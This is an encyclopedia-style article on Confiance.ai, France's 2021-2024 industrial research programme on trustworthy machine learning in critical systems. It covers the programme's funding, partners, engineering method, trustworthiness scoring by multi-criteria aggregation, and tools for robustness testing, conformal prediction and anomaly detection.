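# Confiance.ai: France's industrial programme for trustworthy AI in critical systems

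## Origins, funding and organisation of the programme

Confiance.ai was a French research programme on the use of machine learning in critical systems, whose accidents, breakdowns or errors could seriously harm people or property. It ran from January 2021 to 2024. Nine industrial groups, including Airbus, Renault and Thales, worked with four research institutes on a budget of 45 million euros, much of it public money. They aimed to develop methods and software tools that engineers could use to design, test, deploy and maintain products with learned components, and to provide evidence that those products work as they should. The programme was part of a Grand Défi ("grand challenge"), a type of French state investment programme for disruptive technology. The same Grand Défi also funded work on evaluating AI systems and on technical standards.

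### The engineering problem

In conventional software safety practice, engineers write explicit requirements for what the software must do, and programmers turn each one into code. A reviewer can trace each requirement to the lines that implement it and the tests that exercise those lines, so when a test fails, engineers can find the line to correct.

A self-driving car has to stop for pedestrians, but nobody knows how to write a rule that identifies a pedestrian from the pixel values of a camera image. Engineers instead collect many images, label the pedestrians in them, and let a training algorithm adjust the parameters of a neural network until its outputs match the labels. The network is then a machine-learning component, which means its behaviour comes from data rather than written rules. It is one part of the car, alongside ordinary code such as that for the brakes. A reviewer who inspects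 the network finds millions of numbers, none of which corresponds to the requirement "detect pedestrians".

The engineers can still state the conditions in which the car should work, such as daylight, dry roads and speeds below 50 kilometres an hour. These conditions are its operational design domain, and whether the training images cover them is itself a safety question. If all the images were taken in summer and the car drives under a low winter sun, the data in use differ from the training data. This is a distribution shift, and it means the error rate measured on the test bench no longer reliably predicts the error rate on the road. A dirty lens or a sticker on a road sign tests a different property, robustness, which is the network's ability to keep giving correct outputs when inputs are disturbed or unusual. The manufacturer has to gather all of this into an assurance case, an organised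 body of evidence and argument that the car is safe enough for its stated use. Certification follows when an authorised body formally decides that the product meets set requirements.

Julien Chiaroni, the official who directed the Grand Défi, explained the reasoning behind the programme soon after it began. Chiaroni (2021) wrote in *Vers la confiance, voire la certification, des systèmes à base d'intelligence artificielle* that data are used to estimate a model, not to program it, so the user does not know how the result works and the designer does not know how to guarantee it. He also gave the example of the autonomous car, noting that people had sometimes tricked automated guidance into driving against the traffic by altering what the vehicle perceived.

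Chiaroni's main claim was that trust has to cover the whole AI system and its context, not only the algorithm. The system consists of data and knowledge, one or more algorithms, and the electronics that run them, and its context may change over the product's life. A network that performs well on a workstation may run too slowly on the chip in the car, and a sound training algorithm will still learn from unrepresentative images. He hoped that evidence gathered at each step of design would reduce the number of tests needed at the end. Simulation can supply far more test situations than a road can, but he acknowledged that somebody must qualify the simulator before a regulator will accept its results as proof. He suggested possible ways to do this, such as feeding in real data and comparing simulated tests with physical ones. By early 2021 he had explained well what can go wrong, but the solutions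 still had to be researched.

At the programme's public launch in 2021, Cédric O, then secretary of state for digital affairs, explained *IA de confiance* ("trustworthy AI") as "AI for critical systems", according to the press release *Programme « Confiance.ai »* (2021). This official meaning narrowed the phrase to one area of use and left open what makes AI trustworthy. Chiaroni's article gave a fuller list, which included ethical values and bias as well as reliability, explainability and certification. In the programme's technical work, the phrase came to mean AI whose developers can show with evidence that it meets its stakeholders' expectations.

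### From manifesto to Grand Défi

The state chose the programme's subject in July 2018, a year before the industrial manifesto to which the programme's own publicity traced its origins. *La stratégie nationale pour l'intelligence artificielle*, by France's public audit office, the Cour des comptes (2025), records that the Conseil de l'innovation, the government body that selects the Grands Défis, used its first meeting to pick the question of how to secure, certify and make reliable the systems that use AI. A subject qualified if it involved a little-explored technical barrier, mattered to society, had commercial prospects and could draw on strong French laboratories and firms. By the time of the manifesto, *L'intelligence artificielle au service des entreprises*, by the Ministère de l'Économie et des Finances, already presented Chiaroni as the director.

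The manifesto added customers. Eight groups signed it with the ministry on 3 July 2019: Air Liquide, Dassault Aviation, EDF, Renault, Safran, Thales, Total and Valeo. Dassault Aviation's *AI for Humanity* (2019), the joint press release, lists their shared concerns, including trust, explainability and "even certification", embedded systems, and AI in critical systems generally. They also raised sovereignty, meaning French industry's independence in a technology it expected to need. The signatories promised a shared diagnosis by September and an action plan by the end of the year.

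Five of the eight companies that signed the manifesto in July 2019 became founders of Confiance.ai: Air Liquide, Renault, Safran, Thales and Valeo. The launch release mistakenly gives the number as six because it includes Airbus, which was not one of the eight. The manifesto group later grew to sixteen companies, and the Cour des comptes lists both Airbus and Naval Group among them.

The Grand Défi had three pillars, which correspond closely to the three problems in Chiaroni's article: designing systems safely, evaluating them, and creating standards for certifying them. Confiance.ai was the first pillar, and PRISSMA, a project on the safety of autonomous mobility, was the second. PRISSMA's *The project* describes it as the mobility sector's answer to the evaluation pillar, with two main use cases, driverless shuttles and delivery robots. The second pillar was therefore much narrower than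 the first, since PRISSMA did not cover applications such as factory inspection cameras or aircraft functions, which were within Confiance.ai's remit.

Much of the evaluation work went to LNE, the national metrology and testing laboratory, which led three of PRISSMA's eight work packages, according to its *Rapport d'activité 2021*. One was to define a general protocol for evaluating what a vehicle does. Another was to determine how much of an approval procedure could rest on simulation and how to certify the quality of simulated tests, the difficulty Chiaroni had raised. In the third, LNE was to choose the trials on tracks and test benches. Proofs of concept on shuttles and delivery robots were to follow in 2024. LNE also joined Confiance.ai in 2021, so the two pillars had it in common, along with partners such as Valeo, CEA, Inria and IRT SystemX.

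AFNOR, the French standards association, took charge of the third pillar. ActuIA, a French news site on AI, reported that the state committed 1.2 million euros to it and that AFNOR consulted 260 French organisations and experts in the summer of 2021 before publishing a roadmap. The roadmap covers standards for trust, AI risk and quality management, human oversight, incident reporting, simulation tools and the competence of certification bodies. It also promises smaller firms easier access to standards. Hub France IA's *Plateforme de normalisation de l'IA* (2024) lists increasing the capacity to promote standards that suit France among AFNOR's tasks.

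### What the 45 million euros covered

Sources give three funding figures that do not fully agree. The launch release puts the budget of Confiance.ai alone at 45 million euros for 2021 to 2024. At the launch, transport minister Jean-Baptiste Djebbari said the Programme d'investissements d'avenir, the state's long-running investment fund, was financing Confiance.ai with 30 million euros. By these two figures, the state paid two thirds and the partners the remaining 15 million.

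The third figure is also 30 million, but it covers the whole Grand Défi. *Appel à manifestation d'intérêt* (2020), the call to laboratories that the programme issued before it began, gives this as the funding over four years, to which companies and institutes would add their own contributions. If that is right, Confiance.ai cannot have received all of it, since PRISSMA and AFNOR also drew on the Grand Défi. An earlier announcement supports this reading: in 2019 the Ministère de l'Économie et des Finances promised 100 million euros for three Grands Défis on AI, or about 33 million each. The state may also have increased the funding in the first half of 2021. Either way, on these figures the state put at most 30 million into Confiance.ai and the partners covered at least 15 million.

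Neither the launch release nor a later one, *Le programme Confiance.ai et ANITI signent un partenariat stratégique sur l'IA* (2022), which repeats the 30 million figure, shows how much of the partners' share was cash. The announced staffing of more than 300 full-time equivalents gives a hint. If that meant 300 people working for all four years, 45 million euros would come to 37,500 euros per person per year, well below what an engineer costs a French employer. If it meant 300 person-years in total, the figure would be 150,000 euros per person-year, which is plausible once overheads are included. So either the 300 is a cumulative count or the companies supplied a lot of labour that the budget leaves out.

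The Cour des comptes found that the state had poorly tracked the money and results of its AI Grands Défis. It linked this to the departure of the people who coordinated them, after which the work lost momentum. The criticism also covers a second Grand Défi, on medical diagnosis, and the auditors gave no separate accounts for Confiance.ai.

### The partners and how they worked

The nine industrial founders were Air Liquide (industrial gases), Airbus, Atos and Sopra Steria (both in computing services), Naval Group (warships), Renault, Safran (aircraft engines and equipment), Thales (defence and aerospace electronics) and Valeo (car parts). The four research founders were CEA, the atomic and alternative energies commission; Inria, the national institute for computer science; and two technological research institutes, IRT Saint Exupéry and IRT SystemX. An IRT is a French body in which companies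 and public researchers work on shared projects. EDF, the electricity company, was on the list in December 2020 but not by July 2021. The launch release gives no reason and still names energy among the first sectors of application.

The industrial groups contributed engineers and, most importantly, use cases, which were real tasks from their own plants and products, with the accompanying data and constraints. Six use cases were available by October 2021, and the initial set comprised eleven. CEA, Inria and the institutes contributed research on AI and on dependable systems. IRT SystemX had assembled the consortium and ran the programme. It also employed many of the doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers whom outside laboratories supervised.

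A steering committee of the partners sat above it, chaired at the launch by Emmanuelle Escorihuela. She said there were plenty of demonstrators and the hard part was turning them into industrial products for critical uses. Chiaroni oversaw the Grand Défi from the Secrétariat général pour l'investissement, the office under the prime minister that manages state investment programmes. Bertrand Braunschweig, at IRT SystemX, was the contact for laboratories that wanted to take part.

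The work fell into seven projects. Two served the rest. One of these assembled the shared software environment and the use cases, and the other revised ordinary engineering processes to make room for AI, which led to the programme's end-to-end method. The remaining five developed tools:

- characterising and qualifying AI, for example by measuring robustness or by detecting, during operation, data unlike anything in training;
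- designing algorithms with some guarantee of trust built in from the start;
- engineering data and knowledge, including annotation and checks on how well a dataset covers the operational design domain;
- integration, verification, validation and qualification, with certification as the eventual aim;
- embedded AI, where size, weight, energy and response time limit what a network can do.

The list matches the whole-system argument in Chiaroni's article, with separate teams for data, algorithm and hardware. The two support projects existed mainly to fit the teams' work back together. The teams worked at two sites: Saclay, south of Paris, and Toulouse, the centre of the French aerospace industry. Before work began, the partners had spent nine months on a common roadmap.

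### Calls for projects and public events

The founders did not expect to cover the whole field themselves, so the programme issued three calls for outside help. The first went to academic laboratories on 10 December 2020. Up to 20% of the programme's budget was set aside for academic work, which would be 9 million euros of the later total of 45 million. Applicants had until 25 January to send three pages on one of three themes: systems engineering with AI components, training data, or human interaction. They could propose a short study under contract, a postdoctoral project to bring existing research closer to application, or more basic work, typically a doctorate. Eleven laboratories had joined by October 2021, when the progress release *"Confiance.ai" programme* (2021) reported nine theses and four postdoctoral projects. A year later, ActuIA reported eight theses.

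A second call, on 1 July 2021, was for start-ups and small firms whose technology might help with the same three themes. Twelve joined, with products for simulation, testing, explainability and human-computer interaction. Other organisations joined outside the calls, including LNE, Apsys, Numalis and ONERA, the national aerospace research centre, which is also listed among the eleven laboratories. By late 2022 the programme had about 50 partners.

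The third call, in April 2022, was for the humanities and social sciences. ActuIA reported eleven proposals, seven hearings and four winners. Benoît Leblanc's team would run experiments on how users come to trust an AI system. Enrico Panaï and Laurence Devillers proposed to map the moral situations that arise in the industrial use cases. Marion Ho-Dac and fellow lawyers examined how a system can respect European Union values by design, and Arnaud Latil's group studied how legal messages on an interface affect users' trust. Most of this work was to start in September 2022 and deliver recommendations early in 2023. It therefore had only a few months and came late, halfway through the programme, when the technical projects were well under way.

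The partners presented their work in public each year, starting in Toulouse on 6 October 2021. The 2022 event, now called Confiance.ai Days, took place at the engineering school CentraleSupélec on the Saclay plateau. ActuIA reported that partners there described their first attempts to install the software on their own machines. In March 2022, during the French presidency of the Council of the European Union, the programme also hosted a conference with AFNOR and BDVA, a European association for data and AI. According to CEN and CENELEC (2022), two of the European standards bodies, the conference's theme was the use of voluntary standards to build confidence in AI and support the future European regulation.

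### Links with Toulouse and Quebec

Two research efforts with similar aims predate Confiance.ai. ANITI is an interdisciplinary AI institute in Toulouse with about 200 researchers. It specialises in hybrid AI, which combines learning from data with models that can express constraints and reason logically. DEEL is a joint programme of French and Quebec teams. Confiance.ai's releases name both as allies from the start, but the 2021 releases mention only a "synergy" with DEEL and state that Confiance.ai could rely on it.

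Confiance.ai's collaboration with ANITI was more substantial. They had worked together on robustness and fairness in 2021, and the Toulouse mathematics institute, which the October release lists jointly with ANITI, was among the eleven laboratories from the first call. They signed a formal partnership in September 2022. ANITI would contribute fundamental results on certifiable and hybrid AI, Confiance.ai would test them on industrial use cases, and the two would develop software together. The agreement named explainability, human-AI interaction, hybrid systems, anomaly detection and embedded applications as the first subjects, with one or more of ANITI's research chairs assigned to each. These were plans at the time of signing, and the release announces no transfer of money or finished joint tool.

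The connection with Quebec was even looser at first. In July 2021 a complementary programme there, which became Confiance IA, was "being drawn up", according to *Programme « Confiance.ai »*, and the French partners presented it as evidence of international reach. At that date they intended to cooperate with Quebec but had no shared use cases, staff or software to report.

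## The engineering method and how it scores trustworthiness

The programme's end-to-end method guides a team from the first specification of a machine-learning component to its operation and maintenance. A group from Thales, LNE, CEA, Valeo and IRT SystemX also developed a way to score the trustworthiness of the result. The main sources on both are theoretical papers by the people who built them. The papers show how a team could assess a component, but they do not compare products built with the method to products built without it, so they cannot show that the method makes a system safer.

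The method covers machine learning only. *MBSE to Support Engineering of Trustworthy AI-Based Critical Systems* (Awadid, Robert and Langlois, 2024) excludes other kinds of AI because industry mostly wants to integrate machine learning. The programme's second white paper, *Towards the engineering of trustworthy AI applications for critical systems* (2024), confirms that generative AI was outside its scope.

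### Adapting the safety argument

In *Empowering the trustworthiness of ML-based critical systems through engineering activities*, Mattioli, Delaborde and colleagues (2022) suggest treating training data as detailed requirements, because the data break the usual chain from requirement to test. For a model that inspects welds, the labelled photographs of bad welds are the closest thing to a specification, so they should get the same review.

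They also argue that certification standards should prescribe properties and leave the choice of model and training technique open. They cite an initiative that the US Federal Aviation Administration began in 2016 to find a minimum set of properties sufficient for certification. By 2019 it had three. Intent means that the defined functions are correct and complete with respect to what the system should do. Correctness means that the implementation performs them under foreseeable conditions. Innocuousness means that anything else in the implementation has no unacceptable effect on safety. Innocuousness is hard to apply to a neural network because engineers cannot identify which part of it serves no requirement.

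Mattioli and colleagues acknowledge that the three properties are too abstract to use for certification until they are refined. They add that a model could remain a black box if the safety assessment places no requirement on it. The amount of evidence needed therefore depends on the component's role in the larger product, which fits Chiaroni's whole-system argument.

### One component from specification to monitoring

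A model that inspects photographs of welds illustrates the stages. According to the European Trustworthy AI Foundation's *Renault Welding inspection*, a human operator at Renault checks the welding seams of car bodies because users' safety has a legal dimension, but human error makes the results inconsistent. The model would classify a photograph as OK, KO (defective) or UNKNOWN. *How to build your AI component* prescribes these outputs for a public challenge on this task, announced in IRT SystemX's *Kick-off of the Welding Quality Detection Challenge Confiance.ai* (2025). The stages below come from the 2022 paper, which calls for quality control at each one. In practice, this means adding to a file of evidence as the work proceeds.

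**Domain specification.** The team states what the component must do and under what conditions, and where possible gives each required property a number and a tolerance. The challenge's organisers allowed rotations of up to 30 degrees either way and shifts of up to 20 pixels, according to *ML-Trustworthy Evaluation Protocol*. For blur and brightness, they judged the limit by eye, stopping where the weld was no longer visible. This stage should produce a list of requirements, each traced to a requirement on the data, the model or both.

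In *AI Systems Trustworthiness Assessment* (2024), Awadid, Amokrane-Ferka and colleagues observe that many prototypes have no operational design domain beyond what their training data cover. A check that the data cover the domain can never fail for these prototypes, because the data define the domain.

**Data engineering.** Engineers tag each photograph with attributes such as seam, lighting and angle so they can compare the collection with the operational design domain. They then split the collection into a training set, a validation set for tuning and a test set for the final assessment. The evidence consists of the dataset specification, the coverage figures, the history of cleaning and labelling, and a check that no information has leaked between the sets. If bad welds are rare in the factory, a dataset with realistic proportions will contain few of them, and the team will have to justify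 any rebalancing.

**Model design.** Engineers choose a type of model, train it and adjust its settings on the validation set. They should record which models they compared, why they chose the final one and whether users need explanations of its answers. They should also test the training software, since researchers have found bugs in the most widely used deep-learning frameworks.

**Implementation.** Engineers move the trained network to the computer that will run it in the factory, whose hardware affects response time and power consumption. If they verified a property before the move, they have to show that it still holds.

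**Evaluation.** The team checks the component's accuracy, robustness and explainability against the tolerances from the first stage. In the worst case, a valid demonstration would take millions of test samples. Mattioli and colleagues considered formal proof and simulation interesting but still at an early stage of research in 2022, so the practical remedy is to narrow the operational design domain. A failed test is harder to act on than in ordinary software because the fault may lie in the data, the training program or the framework. The evidence from this stage is a result for every required property, including the conditions under which the model fails.

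During deployment and monitoring, the weld model can return an out-of-domain score with each answer, and a score above 1 marks an image as outside the domain. A factory could send those welds, and the ones marked UNKNOWN, to a human inspector. This stage should produce monitoring records, a maintenance procedure and rules for deciding when a change in the factory calls for new data.

The assurance case draws on all these records and is valid only for the environment they describe. A new camera or a new type of seam changes that environment, so the team would have to revisit the case.

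### From diagrams to the Body of Knowledge

Standards already describe ordinary systems engineering in detail, but Awadid and colleagues found no step-by-step guide to engineering a critical system with learned components. They wrote one as a set of linked diagrams. They took the overall structure from draft standards, chiefly ISO/IEC 5338 on the life cycle of AI systems and SAE's AS 6983. They took the details from the programme's documents and from interviews with its researchers, including only techniques that were mature enough.

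The top-level diagram follows the "V" that systems engineers use, which runs down from system requirements to the design of each part, then back up through integration and testing. For the learned model, the V becomes a W because engineers first train and evaluate the model as an algorithm, then implement it as software.

The team drew the diagrams by adapting Arcadia, a systems-engineering method, and its modelling tool Capella, for which the programme commissioned a plug-in. The diagrams model the engineers' workbench rather than a car or an aircraft. Arcadia describes the workbench from four perspectives: the activities it must support, the functions it must offer, the abstract resources behind them and the concrete software tools. The 2024 paper concentrates on the activities.

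A reader can open the step "evaluate the trained model", then the activity "evaluate robustness", then the lowest level, where each activity corresponds to a method or tool. Awadid and Robert, in *On Assessing ML Model Robustness*, describe that level in full. The process starts from a requirement that gives the largest tolerable change in the model's behaviour for a given intensity of disturbance. The engineer then:

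1. collects the inputs, such as the task, the type of data and the type of disturbance;
2. selects a tool that suits them;
3. disturbs the test images and runs the model on them;
4. compares the results with those on the undisturbed images;
5. reports success if the difference is within the limit, reduces the disturbance and tries again if it is slightly over, or stops and reports if it is far over.

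In an invented example, a model finds 98% of defective welds, and a certain blur is allowed to lower that share by at most 2 percentage points. If the share falls to 97%, the model passes. If it falls to 95.5%, the loss is slightly too large, so the engineer reduces the blur until the loss is within the limit. If it falls to 70%, there is no point in continuing.

The published process does not put numbers on "slightly" and "significantly", so two engineers could treat the same result differently. Reducing the blur shows how much of it the model can withstand, but the original requirement remains unmet unless someone narrows the operational design domain to match.

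The programme recommends this kind of testing first and formal verification only once the tests have gone well. Formal verification uses mathematics to prove that no disturbance within a given range changes the answer. It takes a lot of resources, and some models are too complex for it. Awadid and Robert report that the testing process was tried on weld inspection, demand forecasting and visual industrial control, but the detailed results are confidential. Outsiders can repeat the procedure, but they cannot check how well it worked in those trials.

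When Awadid, Robert and Langlois wrote in 2024, the method did not yet cover every engineering step. The team had tried each technique separately on a use case, but not several in sequence on the same one. IRT SystemX's *Confiance.ai reveals its tool-based methods* later described Renault's weld inspection as the first end-to-end evaluation.

Engineers use all this through a website called the Body of Knowledge. It is built on a knowledge graph, a database of concepts and the relations between them. Mattioli, Tachet and colleagues explain in *ML System Engineering Supported by a Body of Knowledge* (2024) that they collected definitions from standards, research projects and scientific papers, wrote new ones where none fitted, and had data scientists and engineers review the content. An engineer selects an activity, such as evaluating robustness, and gets the relevant diagram with explanatory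 text and criteria for choosing a tool.

Mattioli and colleagues write that the Body of Knowledge can guarantee that stakeholders' varied requirements are met. This claim is too strong, because a guide cannot ensure that people follow it well. They are more careful about regulation, writing that using the method does not in itself guarantee that a system complies, though it may help a company justify that it does.

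### Four steps to a score

The end-to-end method produces dozens of results in different units. In *Towards a holistic approach for AI trustworthiness assessment*, Mattioli, Sohier and colleagues (2023) combine them using techniques from multi-criteria decision aiding, which compares options on several criteria at once. Their assessment has four steps.

The first step is to build a tree. Its root is overall trustworthiness, its branches are groups of attributes, and its leaves are attributes specific enough to assess. The 2023 tree has four main branches: technology, interaction, ethics and trust intermediaries such as certification. Some attributes fit in more than one place, such as explainability, which concerns both ethics and interaction. The authors say they placed these attributes arbitrarily.

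The second step gives each leaf a measure. For the completeness of a dataset, this can be the share of items that are not missing. For a classifier, two common measures are precision and recall. If "positive" means a defective weld, they are:

- precision = true positives / (true positives + false positives), the share of flagged welds that really are defective;
- recall = true positives / (true positives + false negatives), the share of defective welds that the model flags.

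The 2023 paper says a precision near 1 means that the model missed no true positives, but that describes recall. The difference matters for safety. If 20 of 1,000 welds are defective and a model flags ten welds, all of them correctly, its precision is 1 but its recall is 0.5, and ten bad welds go into cars. The 2024 review by Awadid and colleagues gives the correct formulas.

In the third step, a utility function for each attribute converts its measure to a scale from 0, where the property is absent, to 1, where the criterion is fully satisfied. Choosing the function takes judgement. If the production line allows one second per weld, answers in 0.1 and 0.2 seconds might both score 1, since both are well within the limit. The recommended technique is MACBETH, an established way to build such scales from stakeholders' preferences.

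The fourth step combines the converted scores:

u(x) = F(u₁(x₁), …, uₙ(xₙ))

Here x₁ to xₙ are the raw measures, u₁ to uₙ are the utility functions and F is the aggregation function. F must return 0 when every score is 0 and 1 when every score is 1, and it must never fall when a score rises. Many functions meet these conditions, and the choice among them can change which component ranks highest.

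The usual way to combine the criteria is a weighted sum, which treats them as independent. Mattioli and colleagues call this a major limitation, because criteria often interact. They point to the Choquet integral as an alternative, which assigns a weight to every combination of criteria as well as to each criterion alone.

Take two invented components. X scores 0.9 on accuracy and 0.3 on robustness, and Y scores 0.6 on both. With equal weights they tie at 0.6. Now suppose the stakeholders see little value in accuracy without robustness, or the reverse. They give each attribute alone a weight of 0.3 and the pair a weight of 1. The Choquet integral credits the level that both attributes reach at the pair's weight, and anything above it at the weight of the stronger attribute alone:

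- X: 0.3 × 1 + (0.9 − 0.3) × 0.3 = 0.48
- Y: 0.6 × 1 + (0.6 − 0.6) × 0.3 = 0.60

X scores lower than Y, whose accuracy doesn't exceed its robustness, because most of X's accuracy is in excess of its robustness and each excess point earns less than a third of the full credit. *BACQ* (2024), a proposal for benchmarking quantum computers that uses the same integral, calls this relation complementarity, meaning that both scores must be high for the total to be high.

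*The Choquet integral for the aggregation of interval scales* (2008) supports the choice with a proof that, given certain information about a decision maker's preferences and some intuitive conditions, the Choquet integral is the only function that fits. However, the theorem is about representing preferences faithfully, and those preferences may still be a poor guide to danger.

The integral also requires many more judgements. *Mitigating subjectivity and bias in AI development indices* (2024), a study of country rankings, notes that the number of parameters grows exponentially with the number of criteria. For six criteria, stakeholders would have to set 62 weights. Counting only interactions between pairs reduces this to 20, but it means assuming that larger combinations do not matter.

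### What a single score can hide

The Choquet integral penalises a weakness more heavily, but a strength elsewhere can still offset it. Suppose a third invented component, Z, has perfect accuracy and a robustness of 0.45, and the factory considers a robustness below 0.5 unsafe.

| Invented component | Accuracy | Robustness | Equal weights | Choquet integral | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
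| X | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.600 | 0.480 | 0.30 |
| Y | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.600 | 0.600 | 0.60 |
| Z | 1.0 | 0.45 | 0.725 | 0.615 | 0.45 |

The Choquet integral ranks Z above Y, although the factory could not use Z. The 2023 paper also mentions ranking components by their lowest score, which puts Y first but ignores every improvement outside the weakest attribute. For a critical system, it seems safer to set a minimum for each essential attribute and compare totals only among components that meet every minimum.

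The weights also depend on who is asked. A production manager worried about stoppages and a safety engineer worried about crashes could give the same component different total scores, and each score would correctly reflect that person's preferences. A published score therefore means little without the weights and the names of the people who set them.

Mattioli and colleagues, researchers in the programme, write that trustworthiness "cannot be 'measured'" in the strict metrological sense, because a measurement compares a physical property, such as length, with a reference quantity of the same kind. Each attribute of trustworthiness can still be placed on a scale. Delaborde (2022), of the testing laboratory LNE, had already told a workshop that many aspects of trust are subjective, vague or ill-defined. The 2023 paper describes the aggregation step as work in progress.

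### Revisions from 2024 onwards

The programme's later work developed the tree and its measures more than it developed the aggregation. *Combining Data-Driven and Knowledge-Based AI Paradigms* (Mattioli, Pedroza and colleagues, 2022) had grouped the attributes by engineering discipline. By 2024 the four branches of the 2023 tree had been replaced by six: data and knowledge quality, dependability, operability, robustness, explainability and human control. Scores from different versions of the tree are not comparable.

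The 2024 review by Awadid and colleagues also distinguishes attributes that combine others from "atomic" ones, which need a clear observable. The observable can be a metric or an "expected proof", so assessors don't have to invent a number for something like auditability. *An overview of key trustworthiness attributes and KPIs*, a companion survey, likewise pairs attributes with performance indicators or assessment methods.

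*Leveraging Tropical Algebra to Assess Trustworthy AI* (Mattioli, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2024) returns to aggregation, using robustness, uncertainty and monitoring as its example. Tropical algebra replaces addition with taking a minimum or maximum, and multiplication with addition. A total based on minimums can follow the worst score rather than the average, as the case of component Z requires.

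The 2025 weld challenge nevertheless used a weighted mean. *ML-Trustworthy Evaluation Protocol* gives performance 30% of the total, robustness 25%, detection of out-of-domain images 20% and uncertainty handling 15%. Generalisation to new weld types and handling of gradual drift get 5% each. A component with no robustness and perfect marks elsewhere would score 75 out of 100. The organisers rescaled each attribute around preset requirements before averaging, but a component that misses one requirement keeps the points it earned on the others.

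They were stricter within the performance score, where the penalty is 3,000 points for passing a defective weld and 30 for rejecting a good one. The penalty for answering UNKNOWN is 41 points for a defective weld and 20 for a good one, so a model that is uncertain about a weld scores better by abstaining than by approving it. After the warm-up round they also made the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, the main measure of performance and robustness.

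The organisers checked the ranking by scoring imaginary components. One that misclassified 2.5% to 5% of welds and had a 5% error rate in detecting out-of-domain images scored about 90, while one that always answered UNKNOWN scored about 10. This confirms that the formula ranks entries as its designers expected, which is enough for a competition. A factory deciding whether to replace its inspector would also need to know how many defective welds a component with a score of 90 lets through.

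## Tools and industrial trials

In March 2024 the partners opened the programme's method and software catalogue to outsiders. IRT SystemX sorts the components into nine functional sets. Six cover the engineering work: end-to-end engineering, the data life cycle, the life cycle of models and components, component evaluation, component deployment, and management of the system in operation. The other three cover robustness, explainability and uncertainty. Much of the software is open source, so anyone can check what it does, but measured results from the partners' factories are much scarcer.

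### Robustness: transforming the input

CEA-List, a CEA institute, wrote AIMOS (AI Metamorphism Observing Software) under the programme. It uses metamorphic testing, which checks that a given change to the input changes the output as expected, or leaves it unchanged if it should. Unlike an ordinary test, this doesn't require the right answer for every image, so new data doesn't have to be labelled. Engineers derive these relations between input and output from the operational domain, according to a presentation by CEA (2023). For example, a slightly blurred image of a weld should get the same verdict as the sharp one, and if a drone approaches from the left instead of the right, the advised turn should be mirrored.

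The engineer chooses a transformation, such as a rotation or added noise. According to *CAISAR* (2022), a paper on a related verification platform, AIMOS then transforms the inputs, works out the expected outputs, and tests the model on both the original and transformed inputs.

CEA-List's *Can artificial intelligence models be trusted?* reports two trials. In the first, AIMOS varied the focus and exposure of Renault's weld photographs within preset limits and ranked several models by how stable their answers were. In the second, it checked 45 neural networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones, on a use case that Airbus provided. When the angle of approach was mirrored, 42 of the networks were stable in more than 95% of cases, and the other three in only 60% to 70%. *CAISAR* describes the networks' sensitivity to symmetry as "low, but noticeable", which is fair for the 42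 but understates the sensitivity of the other three.

AIMOS can expose a bad model, but it cannot show that a model is good, because a stable model can still be wrong. A network that never advises a turn passes every mirror test, and a weld model that approves every weld is perfectly stable under blur.

The CAISAR platform handles formal verification. CEA-List's *AI robustness and safety characterization software* lists three use cases (ACAS Xu, handwritten digits and Renault's welds) but offers documentation for only the first two. It also lists users at Dortmund Technical University and the University of Edinburgh, which is some evidence that CAISAR is used outside the programme, although CEA-List counts both universities among its academic partners.

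### Uncertainty: conformal prediction

A forecast that a customer will need 500 cubic metres of gas next week is more useful with a margin of error. Conformal prediction adds one to the predictions of any existing model. *PUNCC* (Mendil, Mossina and Vigouroux, 2023) presents a software library for this method. The library's page, *Puncc*, credits ANITI for funding and DEEL for support, so the tool came from the programme's allies. Confiance.ai supplied an industrial trial.

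The engineer sets aside some calibration cases that the model has not learned from and gives each one a score, such as the size of the forecast's error. The threshold δ is then an empirical quantile of those scores:

δ = the (1 − α)(1 + 1/n) quantile of the n scores

Here α is the error rate the engineer will accept. With 99 calibration cases and an α of 10%, 0.9 × (1 + 1/99) is about 0.909. Multiplying that by 99 gives 90, so the threshold is the 90th smallest score. If that score is 40 cubic metres, a forecast of 500 becomes an interval from 460 to 540.

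The choice of the 90th score follows from a simple argument about ranks. Add the new case's score, still unknown, to the 99 others. If the 100 cases are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, the new score is equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks. It is therefore among the lowest 90 with a probability of 90%, and whenever it is, the interval contains the true value. In general:

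P(true value lies in the interval) ≥ 1 − α

This holds for any model and any number of calibration cases, but only on average. If one week in ten is a holiday week, the intervals could contain the true demand in every ordinary week, miss it in every holiday week, and still have 90% coverage. Mendil and colleagues acknowledge that coverage can fall short in some regions of the data, and in a critical system those regions may be the dangerous ones.

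Distribution shift breaks even the average guarantee. If a large customer changes its ordering habits after calibration, the new errors tend to be larger than the old ones, so a new error is no longer equally likely to take any rank among them. If 30% of the new errors exceed 40 cubic metres, the interval meant to cover 90% of cases covers only 70%, and the formula does not detect the drop.

Air Liquide's gas forecasts carried this risk. The company has to keep all its customers supplied, and its dispatchers had been making educated guesses about demand. In a Confiance.ai trial, Mendil, Mossina and colleagues (*Robust Gas Demand Forecasting With Conformal Prediction*, 2022) tested five calibration methods on four forecasting models, although they knew that demand shifts over time. They had around 10,000 observations from more than seven years of weekly consumption. They repeated the test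 on five successive datasets, fitting the models on 80% of the training data, calibrating on the other 20% and testing on a year of data. They measured the intervals' width as well as their coverage, because intervals can reach high coverage simply by being wide.

With a 10% error target, most of the conformal methods were "nearly valid", which is about what one would expect when the cases are not quite exchangeable. They also improved on the models' own uncertainty estimates. The researchers recommended conformalized quantile regression as a starting point for time series, but told companies to check it on their own data. Field testing at Air Liquide was under way in August 2022. The trial is the best documented in the programme, with a published design, a stated target and a conference paper.

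### Monitoring: leaving the domain

A shift can invalidate these intervals without warning, so something else has to detect it. In *The wall of safety for AI*, Braunschweig, Gelin and Terrier (2022) wanted components that monitor themselves. Such components need an operational design domain defined as formally as possible, an alert when the system nears the domain's boundary, and a mechanism that stops the system once it is outside.

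Confiance AI's *Industrial and Trustworthy AI Challenge*, which announced the weld competition, limits brightness to between 60 and 140 lumens, rotation to 10 degrees either way and displacement to 5 millimetres, or about 100 pixels. Ordinary code can check some of these limits, for example by measuring a photograph's brightness and returning UNKNOWN if it is out of range.

Other changes, such as an oil film on the lens, are harder to put into a rule. For these, engineers can train a second model on normal data to give each new input an anomaly score. They then choose a cut-off score. A lower cut-off flags more unusual inputs but also sends more ordinary ones to the operator. A brochure by IRT SystemX describes TADkit, which gathers more than ten anomaly-detection methods for time series such as sensor readings. The programme applied these methods to use cases from Air Liquide and Naval Group.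 The institute rates TADkit at technology readiness level 3, an experimental proof of concept on the usual nine-level scale.

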